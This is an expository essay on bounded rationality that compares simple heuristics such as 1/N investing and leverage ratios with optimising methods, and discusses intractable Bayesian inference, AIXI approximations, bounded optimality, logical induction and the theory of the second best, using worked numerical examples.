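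The calculation also assumes that returns follow a bell curve that never changes, so the model has the right form and only its numbers are uncertain. Gigerenzer presents the result as a lesson about a world in which much is unknown, but here estimation error alone is enough to make 1/N win.

### Can optimisers do better?

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blamed the inputs, arguing that nobody should forecast returns from the last five or ten years alone. Collins recounts that in February 2009, data from the previous five years would have implied that shares lose more than 5% a year while safer bonds earn 3%, in which case nobody would hold shares. Kritzman and colleagues built over 50,000 portfolios from 13 data sets, using either no return forecasts, a constant forecast from a long earlier period, or forecasts from all the data up to that point. The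 optimised portfolios usually beat 1/N.

This is a fair criticism of the test, though DeMiguel and colleagues had also tried using all the data up to each point, which helped only slightly. Two of the three remedies also work by ignoring recent returns, so they support simplifying the inputs as much as optimising. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) restated their case and added that if 1/N won, all information about returns and risks would have to be worthless. That doesn't follow, because the information could be valuable and still be worth less than what investors lose through errors in using it.

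*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) found that Markowitz's approach pays off for investors with modest forecasting ability, but Collins doubts that many investors have such ability.

A more promising reply is to mix the two rules. Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz meets Talmud*, put a share δ of the portfolio into an optimised rule and the rest into 1/N. If the optimised rule is right on average, the expected loss compared with the true best portfolio is

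(1 − δ)² × B + δ² × V

where B is the loss from the bias of 1/N and V is the loss from the variance of the optimised rule. The best share is δ = B/(B + V). If B and V are equal, the blend is half and half and loses only half as much as either rule alone. An investor has to estimate δ too, but that is a single number.

Tu and Zhou tested this on a simulated market with 25 assets and 120 months of data. The table shows the average yearly return, after a deduction for risk, for Markowitz's rule and three refinements of it. The same figure for 1/N alone was 3.85%.

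| Optimised rule | Alone | Blended with 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| Markowitz | −81.09% | 3.84% |
| Jorion | −7.85% | 5.79% |
| MacKinlay and Pástor | 1.78% | 1.86% |
| Kan and Zhou | 1.61% | 5.09% |

Two of the four blends clearly beat 1/N, although none of the optimised rules did so alone.

*Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2024) explains why 1/N is so hard to beat. Suppose one common factor, such as the state of the economy, drives all share prices, and each share also has independent movements with variance σ². An equal split over N shares keeps the common part, while the independent movements add only σ²/N to the portfolio's variance. In a simulation based on US data, where the best possible yearly Sharpe ratio was 0.50, 1/N reached 0.41 with five assets and 0.49 with 50.

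Real markets have more than one factor, which leaves some room to improve on 1/N. Yuan and Zhou blended 1/N with the portfolio that has the lowest estimated variance, using 30 years of data at a time. With 20 assets, the blend had a Sharpe ratio of 0.92, against 0.72 for 1/N alone. With 50 assets, the ratios were 0.71 and 0.68, and with 100 the blend had no advantage. Yuan and Zhou got much larger gains by adding portfolios that machine-learning programs had chosen using facts about each company. The best of seven programs raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.52 to 1.26, or from 0.51 to 1.08 without the smallest companies. They warn that such profits tend to shrink over time. Picking the best program after seeing the results is also subject to the optimiser's curse, though even the weakest program reached 0.85.

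The same problem affects the research as a whole. Collins reports that Hsu and colleagues concluded in 2018 that most of the published advantage of optimised portfolios disappears after correcting for the number of strategies researchers have tried.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the 2009 study with data up to 2023. Again no strategy beat 1/N in every data set, but more strategies than before beat it in some. On the US shares in the last row of the earlier table, Markowitz's rule now scored 0.42 and 1/N scored 0.19.

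Newer methods often simplify the problem before optimising. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) first calculates how many assets to include and then optimises over only that many, because each extra asset adds opportunities but also more numbers to estimate. *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) uses AI agents to choose the shares. Between October 2021 and April 2024, one of its portfolios had a higher Sharpe ratio than an equal split (1/N) over the S&P 500, but the p-value was 0.067 and the period was short, so the evidence is weak. In November 2026, *Revisiting Equity-Bond Diversification under Tail Risk and Structural Market Change* still used 1/N as a benchmark because it is robust to estimation error.

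The 1/N rule doesn't specify what counts as an asset. As Collins points out, someone with two bonds and three stocks could set N to five or to two, which puts either 40% or 50% of the money into bonds. In most of the studies, the assets were whole industries or countries, so they were largely diversified before anyone applied the rule.

### Simple and complex rules for banks

Bank regulators face a similar choice. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that can absorb losses, mainly shareholders' money. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, so it treats every asset alike. The risk-weighted ratio first weights each asset by its riskiness, which large banks may calculate with their own models.

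For example, suppose a bank has €4 billion of capital, €80 billion of highly rated mortgage securities with a risk weight of 20%, and €20 billion of business loans with a risk weight of 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are 16 + 20 = €36 billion, so its risk-weighted capital ratio is 11%, which looks comfortable. Its leverage ratio is 4%. If the securities lose 5% of their value, the bank loses all its capital.

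In the 2014 Bank of England study *Taking Uncertainty Seriously*, David Aikman, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues tested which measures would have identified the large banks that failed in the financial crisis. Simple indicators often did better than complex ones. For example, the leverage ratio did better than the risk-weighted ratio. A decision tree with a few yes/no questions did about as well as regressions that used more information. In simulations of capital requirements, simple methods also sometimes beat complex ones, especially when data were scarce or extreme losses were relatively common.

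This is good evidence that the risk weights were badly wrong before 2008, but it comes from a single crisis in which many banks failed for related reasons. Few countries limited the leverage ratio at the time, so most banks had no reason to manipulate it. A bank that only has to meet a leverage ratio can gain by swapping safe assets for riskier ones with higher returns, because both require the same capital. If many banks did this, the ratio would become a worse predictor. Regulators now generally use both measures.

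### Choosing what is good enough in the most cases

Another response to an unreliable model is robust satisficing, which means setting a requirement and choosing the option that meets it over the widest range of models. It extends Simon's satisficing by adding protection against errors in the model. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, who also wrote *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2020), developed a formal version called info-gap theory.

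Suppose an agent needs at least 5. It doesn't know how wrong its model is, so it lets h stand for the size of the error and works out the worst result for each option:

| Option | Best estimate | Worst result at error h | Largest h that still gives 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 − 4h | 1.25 |
| B | 7 | 7 − h | 2 |

A maximiser who trusts the estimates picks A, while a robust satisficer picks B, which can tolerate a larger error. If the satisficer needed 8, it would also pick A, because B falls short even if the model is right.

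Critics object that this is expected utility maximisation described differently. Suppose the results follow bell curves, with mean 10 and standard deviation 4 for A, and mean 7 and standard deviation 1 for B. The probability of getting at least 5 is then 89% for A and 98% for B. This ranking must match the table's, because 1.25 and 2 are the numbers of standard deviations by which the estimates exceed the requirement. Choosing the option most likely to reach a target is the same as maximising expected utility when reaching it has a utility of 1 and missing it 0.

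*The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) gives similar results for investing. Every fixed portfolio is optimal for some combination of expected returns and covariances. Splitting money equally across N assets, known as 1/N, is the Bayesian choice for an investor whose beliefs treat all assets alike. An investor who plans for the worst case also moves towards 1/N as the possible errors grow without limit.

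Defenders can reply that the agent in the example didn't need the bell curves, only a judgement that A's result is four times as sensitive to errors as B's. That judgement may be possible even in a large world, where nobody can list the outcomes. Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2017), in *Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty*, go further and argue that optimising is by definition impossible in such situations. But the judgement about sensitivity affects the choice much as a prior would. If A were only twice as sensitive as B, A would tolerate an error of 2.5 and the agent would pick it.

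The objection is therefore mostly right about the mathematics, but it doesn't make the method useless. An all-or-nothing utility is reasonable for a company that goes bankrupt below 5. It fits poorly when more is always better, since an agent with it would prefer a guaranteed 5 to a gamble with a 99% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of 4.9.

### When the world changes

Change often favours simple rules because it makes old data less useful. In the formula for Markowitz's rule, the months of data needed depend on the number of assets and the two Sharpe ratios. If expected returns shift every ten years or so, an investor never has more than about 120 relevant months, however long the records are.

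A simple rule can still fail if the change affects something it relies on. For example, suppose a cue used to point to the right option in 70% of pairs. One person keeps using it in the old direction, while another relearns the direction from a single new pair.

| The cue is now right in | Keeping the old direction | Relearning from one pair |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of pairs | 60% | 52% |
| 30% of pairs | 30% | 58% |

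The fixed rule is better if the cue has only become weaker, but if the cue has reversed, the rule will keep doing worse than guessing.

How well 1/N performs also depends on the market. In one set of simulations by DeMiguel and colleagues, the assets' independent movements had a volatility of about 20% a year, as in the US stock market. With ten assets and 30 years of data, 1/N beat Markowitz's rule. When the researchers raised that volatility to 75%, the monthly Sharpe ratio of 1/N fell from 0.136 to 0.084, while the best possible ratio stayed at 0.148. Markowitz's rule then beat 1/N, again with 30 years of data. Gelmini and Uberti found more strategies that beat 1/N in their data, and they likewise attribute this to more volatile markets. High volatility alone is therefore not a good reason to prefer a simple rule.

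It is often hard to tell in time which kind of change has happened. A cue that is still right 60% of the time has a 17% chance of being wrong in most of ten new pairs, which would lead someone to reverse it by mistake.

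## When is approximating the ideal too expensive to be worthwhile?

Approximating the ideal isn't worthwhile when the improvement in the decision is too small to justify the extra computation. For some problems with many interacting parts, computing the exact answer would take far longer than the age of the universe, and accepting an approximate answer doesn't always shorten the computation. However, finding the best heuristic for a problem can take just as long. Whether either approach is feasible depends mostly on the structure of the problem.

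### What makes a problem intractable

Computer scientists judge a method by how its running time grows with the size of the problem. Here are the times for two methods on a computer that performs a billion steps per second:

| Size (n) | Method with n³ steps | Method with 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.00003 seconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.0002 seconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 0.001 seconds | 40 trillion years |

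With a computer a thousand times faster, the first method could handle problems ten times as large in the same time, while the second could handle only ten more items.

A problem is intractable if no method can solve every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Intractability is very hard to prove, so researchers usually show that a problem is NP-hard instead. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for thousands of others, including many that people have tried to solve quickly for decades. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

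One of these problems is satisfiability, which is deciding whether a set of true/false statements can meet every condition on a list. For example, suppose that at least one of A and B must be true, C must be true if A is, and B and C can't both be true. Two of the eight combinations of true and false meet all three conditions. With 100 statements there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and every known method needs an exponential search in some cases.

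### Why Bayesian inference is hard

A Bayesian network is a compact way to store beliefs about many variables. For each variable, it lists the probability of each value given the variables that directly influence it, called its parents. The probability of a complete description of the world is then the product

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

With 30 yes/no variables that have at most three parents each, 240 numbers are enough. A full table would need about a billion.

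However, compact storage doesn't make questions easy to answer. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that this is essentially because a network can encode a satisfiability problem. In the example above, suppose separate fair coin flips decide whether A, B and C are true, and add a variable that is true when all the conditions hold. Its probability is 2/8, because two of the eight combinations meet all the conditions. If no combination worked, the probability would be 0, so anyone who can calculate it can also solve the satisfiability problem.

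Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that finding approximate answers is NP-hard too. Suppose someone had a fast method that always came within 0.4 of the real probability. They could use it to estimate the probability that A is true, given that all the conditions hold. If the method gives 0.5 or more, the real probability is at least 0.1, so some solution has A true. If it gives less than 0.5, the real probability is below 0.9, so some solution has A false. They can fix A accordingly, then do the same for B and each remaining statement. They can quickly check the resulting combination, and if it fails, there was no solution.

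Random simulation doesn't solve this problem. It works well when there is no evidence to account for, since 10,000 simulated runs usually give a probability to within one percentage point. When there is evidence, the simplest method discards every run that contradicts it. If only one combination of 100 statements fits the evidence, about one run in 2¹⁰⁰ is usable. Huggins reports that cleverer randomised methods can't succeed in general either, under standard assumptions. Dagum and Luby found a fast randomised method in 1997 for networks without extreme probabilities, so the hard networks are those in which some variables almost determine others.

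### Does approximation rescue Bayesian models of thought?

Psychologists who model thinking as Bayesian inference often respond to the objection that exact inference is intractable by saying that the brain only approximates it. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, argues that this response is not enough. Its example is finding the most probable explanation, which is the combination of hypotheses that is most probable given some observations. This is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest. Even finding one whose probability is above some fixed level, however low, is NP-hard.

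This may surprise modellers, because their approximate programs often run quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues reply that the programs do this only on some kinds of input, while the psychological theory is usually stated for all kinds, and they recommend stating which kinds the theory covers. For example, if 100 yes/no variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, one can find the probability of the last by working along the chain, with about 400 multiplications. The same approach works for any network with low "tree-width", which roughly means never having to consider many variables together. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, adds that each variable must also have few possible values, and that researchers know less about which restrictions make approximation easy.

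This argument is correct, but it leaves room for Bayesian models because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and everyday problems may be much easier. Levy (2023) raises a stronger objection in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, arguing that on a reasonable understanding of "approximation", it is a mistake to view the mind as approximating Bayesian rationality.

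### Scaling down AIXI

No computer can run AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every environment a program could generate. Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, describes a limited version called AIXItl in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each one t steps per decision. Each program must propose an action and estimate the future reward.

Before its first decision, AIXItl checks every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate their reward. At each decision, it runs them all and follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl is at least as good as any program that has such a proof and stays within the limits on length and computation time.

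AIXItl's time per decision is on the order of 2ˡ × t. Even with l = 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, and a billion programs run per second, one decision would take 40 trillion years. Useful programs are much longer than that. Checking the proofs would take even more time, because the proofs are longer than the programs. Hutter calls the factor 2ˡ "unreasonably large". AIXItl also excludes any program that acts well but can't support its choices with a provable estimate, which may rule out many good heuristics.

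*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) gives up much more generality, and the resulting agent runs on an ordinary workstation. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, considers only models that predict the next bit of experience from a limited number of recent bits, with a higher prior for simpler models. It can average over all of these efficiently. Instead of examining every possible future, it samples between a few hundred and 25,000 of them for each decision. With enough experience it came close to optimal play on eight small tasks, including these:

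| Task | Moves of experience | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The researchers also tried a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are worth catching.

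This agent relies partly on heuristics. In theory, AIXI explores whenever the information is worth it, but it has to plan very far ahead to work this out. That would have taken too much computation, so the researchers made the agent take random actions while it was learning. They also replaced its planner with a cruder one that tries each possible next action, continues with random moves and averages the results. On six of the eight tasks, the cruder planner came within 0.03 points per move of the full planner. It failed badly on a task that required several steps in the right order, scoring −0.97 compared with the full planner's 3.97.

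*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) made it easier to give such an agent background knowledge. This moves the agent further from AIXI's original aim of learning everything from scratch.

### Priors that make AIXI behave badly

Even unlimited computation would not guarantee good behaviour. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed priors that give some probability to every computable environment but still make AIXI act absurdly.

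A dogmatic prior can keep an agent from ever correcting a false belief. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent thinks the odds are 10 to 1 that departing from a routine leads to a reward of 0 forever. Departing is then worth at most 1/11, so the agent follows the routine as long as it expects more than that from doing so. If its belief is false, experience can't correct it, because the true and false hypotheses make the same predictions until the agent departs. Leike and Hutter proved that such a prior exists for any routine a computer can follow.

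AIXI measures the simplicity of an environment by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and that length depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters little for pure prediction, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. It matters more for an agent, which never sees the results of actions it didn't take, whereas a predictor sees what happens next whatever it predicted. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory relative to the choice of language. They also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore gives no reason to prefer it to any other policy.

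Nobody would choose these contrived priors on purpose, but there is no accepted definition of a natural language that would rule them out. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a further prior, which stops AIXItl from taking any action. Extra exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true.

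### Choosing the best program

An alternative is to stop asking which action is best and ask which program is best for a given machine. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that a chess program can be certain to find the right move and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They propose bounded optimality as the goal for AI:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

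E is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs program l in them. "Argmax" means the program with the highest V. An ideal reasoner, by definition, also maximises expected utility, but over all conceivable ways of responding to observations, including those that no program could produce in time.

Only finitely many programs fit on a machine with limited memory, so one of them must be the best. That program doesn't have to contain probabilities or a utility function, because the utility function is part of the designer's problem of choosing which one to use.

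In the simplest case, the machine has a few rules to choose from and time has a fixed price. Russell and Subramanian proved that the best program then runs only the rule with the highest value of

quality − (cost per second × seconds needed)

Their example is a machine that sorts mail by reading addresses. With invented numbers for three rules:

| Rule | Share of letters sorted correctly | Seconds | Net value at 0.01 per second | Net value at 0.06 per second |
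|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.80 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 0.90 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Thorough | 0.95 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The thorough rule is best only if time costs almost nothing.

An uncertain deadline has a similar effect. In an example from the same work, rules with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. The highest-quality rule has a 30% chance of finishing before the deadline, so its expected value is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The middle rule has a higher expected value, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

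Russell and Subramanian could construct optimal programs for simple cases like these, but not for chess. The definition also requires a probability for each environment, so in a large world, where nobody can list all the possibilities, the designer faces the same difficulty as the ideal reasoner.

### What is one more calculation worth?

An agent can also decide as it goes whether to keep thinking. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the choice, minus the loss from the time and resources the computation uses.

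Suppose option A is certainly worth 10, and B is worth either 4 or 14 with equal probability. B is worth 9 on average, so without further thought the agent picks A. A calculation that reveals B's value would let the agent pick B half the time and get 14, and otherwise keep A and get 10, for an average of 12. The calculation is therefore worth doing if the resources it uses are worth less than 2. If A were worth 15, the calculation would be useless, because its result could never change the choice.

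However, judging calculations one at a time can be misleading. Suppose A is worth 10, and B is the sum of two unknown numbers, each equally likely to be 0 or 6. Calculating one number changes B's expected value from 6 to either 3 or 9, so A still looks better and the calculation appears worthless. But an agent that calculates both numbers will find that B is worth 12 a quarter of the time, and choosing B in those cases gains 2 × ¼ = 0.5 on average. To spot this, the agent has to consider combinations of calculations, and their number grows exponentially. Russell and Subramanian note that deciding how to think is often harder than the original problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage suspected that making allowances for the effort of thinking would lead to a paradox, but he could not prove it.

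Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use the same trade-off to study people, in a method called resource-rational analysis. The researcher describes the problem a person is solving, lists the available mental operations and the time and effort each takes, works out which procedure best balances results against time and effort, and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

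Work in this tradition can explain why people often decide after very little thought. Suppose A is the better option with probability 0.7, and a person can only learn this by imagining outcomes one at a time, each of which favours A with probability 0.7. Relying on one imagined outcome gives the right choice 58% of the time, and following the majority of three gives it 61% of the time. No number of outcomes raises this above 70%. If the effort of imagining each outcome is as bad as losing two percentage points of accuracy, it is best to stop after one. Edward Vul and colleagues made a similar argument in 2014.

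On this view, a heuristic can be the best use of a limited mind even when it is less accurate than the ideal. The method's weakness is that a researcher who can adjust both the list of operations and the resources each one requires can make many kinds of behaviour look optimal, much as one can find a prior to match almost any rule. The analysis is more convincing when those requirements are measured separately.

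### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines rational reasoning for agents that can't work out every logical consequence of their beliefs. It starts with the problem of assigning a probability to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require an ideal Bayesian to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

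Their solution, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner must set prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For instance, if the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents for one remote digit after another, a trader could sell it shares and pay out an average of about 10 cents on each. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

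Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run such a reasoner and that its probabilities eventually settle down and obey the laws of probability, but this may take a very long time. The longer version of the work, *Logical Induction* (2016), mentions that after 17 days of learning the reasoner might give "A and B" a probability of 0.12 and B alone 0.01, which by the usual formula would make the probability of A given B 1,200%. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need.

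*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. Its agent faces a long series of choices, such as between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π. The agent considers many hypotheses instead of computing the digit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, and the hypotheses bid for control of each decision. The winner pays what it promised and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. If the agent can't predict the digits, it learns to value them at 0.5 and take the 0.6. More generally, if the agent can always quickly identify an option that pays at least a certain amount, its average reward will be at least that amount in the long run.

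This guarantee also applies only in the limit. An agent that earned nothing in its first billion decisions could still meet the criterion, because a finite number of bad results doesn't affect a long-run average. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that if the agent considers every hypothesis that a computer can run within a certain time limit, it must exceed that limit itself, though only slightly. They present this as a trade-off with bounded optimality, since boundedly optimal programs are hard to design, while an agent like theirs is easy to construct but only sure to behave reasonably in the long run.

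### Choosing a heuristic can be intractable too

Finding the best version of a heuristic can be intractable, even though Gigerenzer and other critics of Bayesian models have used intractability as an argument for heuristics. Take-the-best needs at most one check per cue once the cues are in order, but someone has to choose the order. The nine cues for German cities can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and 20 cues in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon proved in 2006 that finding the order with the fewest errors is NP-hard. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee an error count within any fixed multiple of the minimum.

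People also need to know which heuristic to use when. The theory of ecological rationality describes the mind as having an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics that suit different situations. Maria Otworowska and colleagues argued in 2018 that putting together a toolbox that fits its environment is itself intractable in general. In 2021 Patricia Rich and colleagues argued from this that if nobody can reliably find the right heuristics, the standard of rationality that heuristics offer may be as far out of people's reach as ideal reasoning. Evolution and culture have had much more time to search than any individual, but the time required grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so it soon exceeds what even they have had.

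Defenders of heuristics can reply that nobody needs the best possible toolbox. Take-the-best sorts the cues by validity, which is quick, and on the German cities data this order fits almost as well as the best one. This reply works for these data, but the proofs show that it can't hold for every environment. So defenders have to say which environments are easy, as Kwisthout and colleagues ask Bayesian modellers to do. Some of the defenders' best evidence is Şimşek's finding that cumulative dominance, which makes the exact weights unimportant, is common in real data sets with yes/no cues.

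## Is reasoning that is closer to the ideal always better?

Reasoning that gets closer to the ideal in one respect can produce worse results if it still falls short in another, because the two flaws may have partly cancelled each other out. Most philosophers who discuss the problem still use the ideal to judge reasoning, but they disagree about whether limited agents should try to imitate it.

### Correcting one flaw at a time

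Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event with a 50% chance happens, so the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. An agent wrongly believes the chance is 60%, but it is also cautious and buys only when the price is at least ten cents below what it thinks the ticket is worth. An ideal reasoner who wants to win as much as possible on average would have neither flaw.

The cautious agent never pays more than 50 cents, so it never buys at a loss. If someone removes the caution without changing the belief, the agent will buy a ticket at 58 cents and lose 8 cents on average.

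The table shows the average gain per ticket offered if the price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $1.

| Belief | Margin | Highest price paid | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 cents | 50 cents | 12.5 cents |
| 60% | None | 60 cents | 12.0 cents |
| 50% | 10 cents | 40 cents | 12.0 cents |
| 50% | None | 50 cents | 12.5 cents |

The agent with both flaws does as well as the ideal reasoner, and correcting either flaw alone makes it worse off. Let a be the amount by which the belief is too high and b the margin, both in dollars. The loss compared with the ideal is then

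(a − b)²/2 = a²/2 + b²/2 − ab

Without the last term, reducing either flaw would always help. The same is true if the belief is too low, because a is then negative and the two flaws add up. If the agent believed 80% instead of 60%, partly correcting the belief would help even with the margin in place. So whether a step towards the ideal helps depends on the agent's other flaws.

### The theory of the second best

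In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result about such situations. An economy that uses its resources as well as possible meets certain conditions, such as each price being equal to the cost of producing one more unit. *Theory of Second Best* shows that if a monopoly sets one price above that cost, it is generally no longer best to meet the other conditions, even where this is still possible. For example, if a monopoly overcharges for butter, people will buy too much margarine when it sells at cost, and a small tax on margarine may improve matters.

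The theorem is narrower than the slogan "don't approximate the ideal". Schwarz points out in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that it concerns the rates at which one thing should trade off against another. It also applies only when the best amount of one thing depends on the amounts of the others. In *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, Daoust (2024) lists some signs of this: things may work only in combination (a car and petrol), replace each other (two cars) or interfere with each other (driving and drinking). The theorem needs at least three quantities, so the ticket example illustrates its lesson but is not an application of it.

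Daoust does apply it to beliefs. Anna gives the probabilities a, b and c to the claims A, B and not-B. She knows that A and B are independent and that there is a 50% chance that both are true. Her distance from the ideal is

(ab − 0.5)² + (b + c − 1)²

Daoust then restricts which combinations of probabilities Anna can hold, so that she can't reach a distance of 0. The best remaining combination has a distance of 0.0198, but its values for b and c add up to only 0.94. If Anna made them add up to 1, as the laws of probability require, her distance would be at least 0.0245.

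The restrictions are invented equations with no basis in psychology, so this shows only that the problem can arise. Daoust also concedes that the framework limits which beliefs an agent can hold, not which calculations it can carry out. The framework therefore doesn't fit many of the problems that matter to researchers who study limited reasoning.

### When does coherence pay?

Beliefs are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel argues that getting closer to coherence is worthwhile even for people who will never reach it. According to Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Staffel shows that incoherent beliefs can always be moved towards coherence in some way that is certain both to make them more accurate and to reduce the agent's losses from a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together guarantee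 a loss.

For example, suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5. They would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they would spend $1.20 to get $1 back, a certain loss of 20 cents. The table measures inaccuracy by the sum of the squared errors.

| Rain | No rain | Certain loss | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
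|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 20 cents | 0.340 | 0.740 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 10 cents | 0.325 | 0.725 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | None | 0.320 | 0.720 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | None | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Moving down the first three rows improves accuracy whether or not it rains. The beliefs in the last row are also coherent, but if it rains they are less accurate than the original beliefs. So the result guarantees that a good correction towards coherence exists, but not that every such correction is good. Finding a good one is easy with two beliefs but may be very hard with thousands.

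Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, finds that non-ideal agents do not always get the best results by forming new beliefs the way ideal agents do. With the logical inductor described earlier, for instance, applying the standard formula for conditional probability to its early beliefs can give results far above 100%. Daoust quotes Staffel's conclusion that people who can't comply with one principle of rationality must sometimes violate others to be as rational as they can.

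### What would a perfect adviser recommend?

*Reasoning with heuristics* (Karlan, 2021) uses the theory of the second best to defend heuristics. People can't execute the ideal rule perfectly, so they have to choose between a heuristic and their own flawed attempt at the rule. The heuristic is often more accurate.

Karlan imagines an adviser who reasons perfectly and also knows what the person she is advising can and can't do. Her advice would take those limits into account, so it could differ from what she would do herself. If the ticket buyer can't correct its belief, she would tell it to keep the ten-cent margin, though she would never use one.

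Karlan calls heuristic reasoning a local maximum. Someone on a hill may be higher than anywhere else they can reach, even if there is a mountain across the valley, and walking partway to the mountain would only take them down. Karlan adds that a heuristic can come close to the ideal in accuracy while using a completely different method. So "approximating the ideal" can describe a heuristic's results accurately without describing how it reasons.

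The argument is convincing, but Karlan's explanation for the accuracy of take-the-best is incomplete. He suggests that extra information overwhelms or confuses people. That can't explain why take-the-best also beat regression in computer tests, which it did because it was less sensitive to chance patterns in small samples.

Whether a heuristic is a maximum also depends on the alternatives. On the 20 data sets described earlier, a Bayesian method with a moderate prior, run on a computer, did better than tallying, so an adviser would recommend it to anyone who could use it. The adviser also has to know the environment. Karlan accepts that heuristics work well only in environments like those people normally encounter, whereas valid deduction from true premises leads to true conclusions everywhere.

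### Good procedures that lead to bad choices

A sensible heuristic will sometimes produce a choice that looks irrational. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes a traveller who wants a hotel room for less than $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and breakfast. She passes up a much better room for $100 because it is six miles away, then takes the first room that meets all her criteria, though only barely. If someone pointed out that the room she passed up was better, she would probably change her booking.

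In 1921 the economist Frank Knight wrote that the rational thing to do is to be irrational when thinking isn't worth the time and effort. Thorstad finds this too paradoxical and considers two ways to avoid the paradox. Simon called behaviour rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, but that would make the traveller's booking rational and leave her no reason to change it. Other philosophers count any choice that is good enough as rational. Thorstad objects that this would make it rational for a home seller to turn down a higher offer that adds no delay or risk, because the lower one is good enough.

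Thorstad's own solution is to judge the choice and the procedure separately, each by whether it has the highest expected utility. Suppose that by comparing all the hotels, the traveller would on average find a room worth $30 more to her, but would spend time she values at $50. Taking the first acceptable room is then the rational procedure, but booking it when she has already seen a better one is still an irrational choice.

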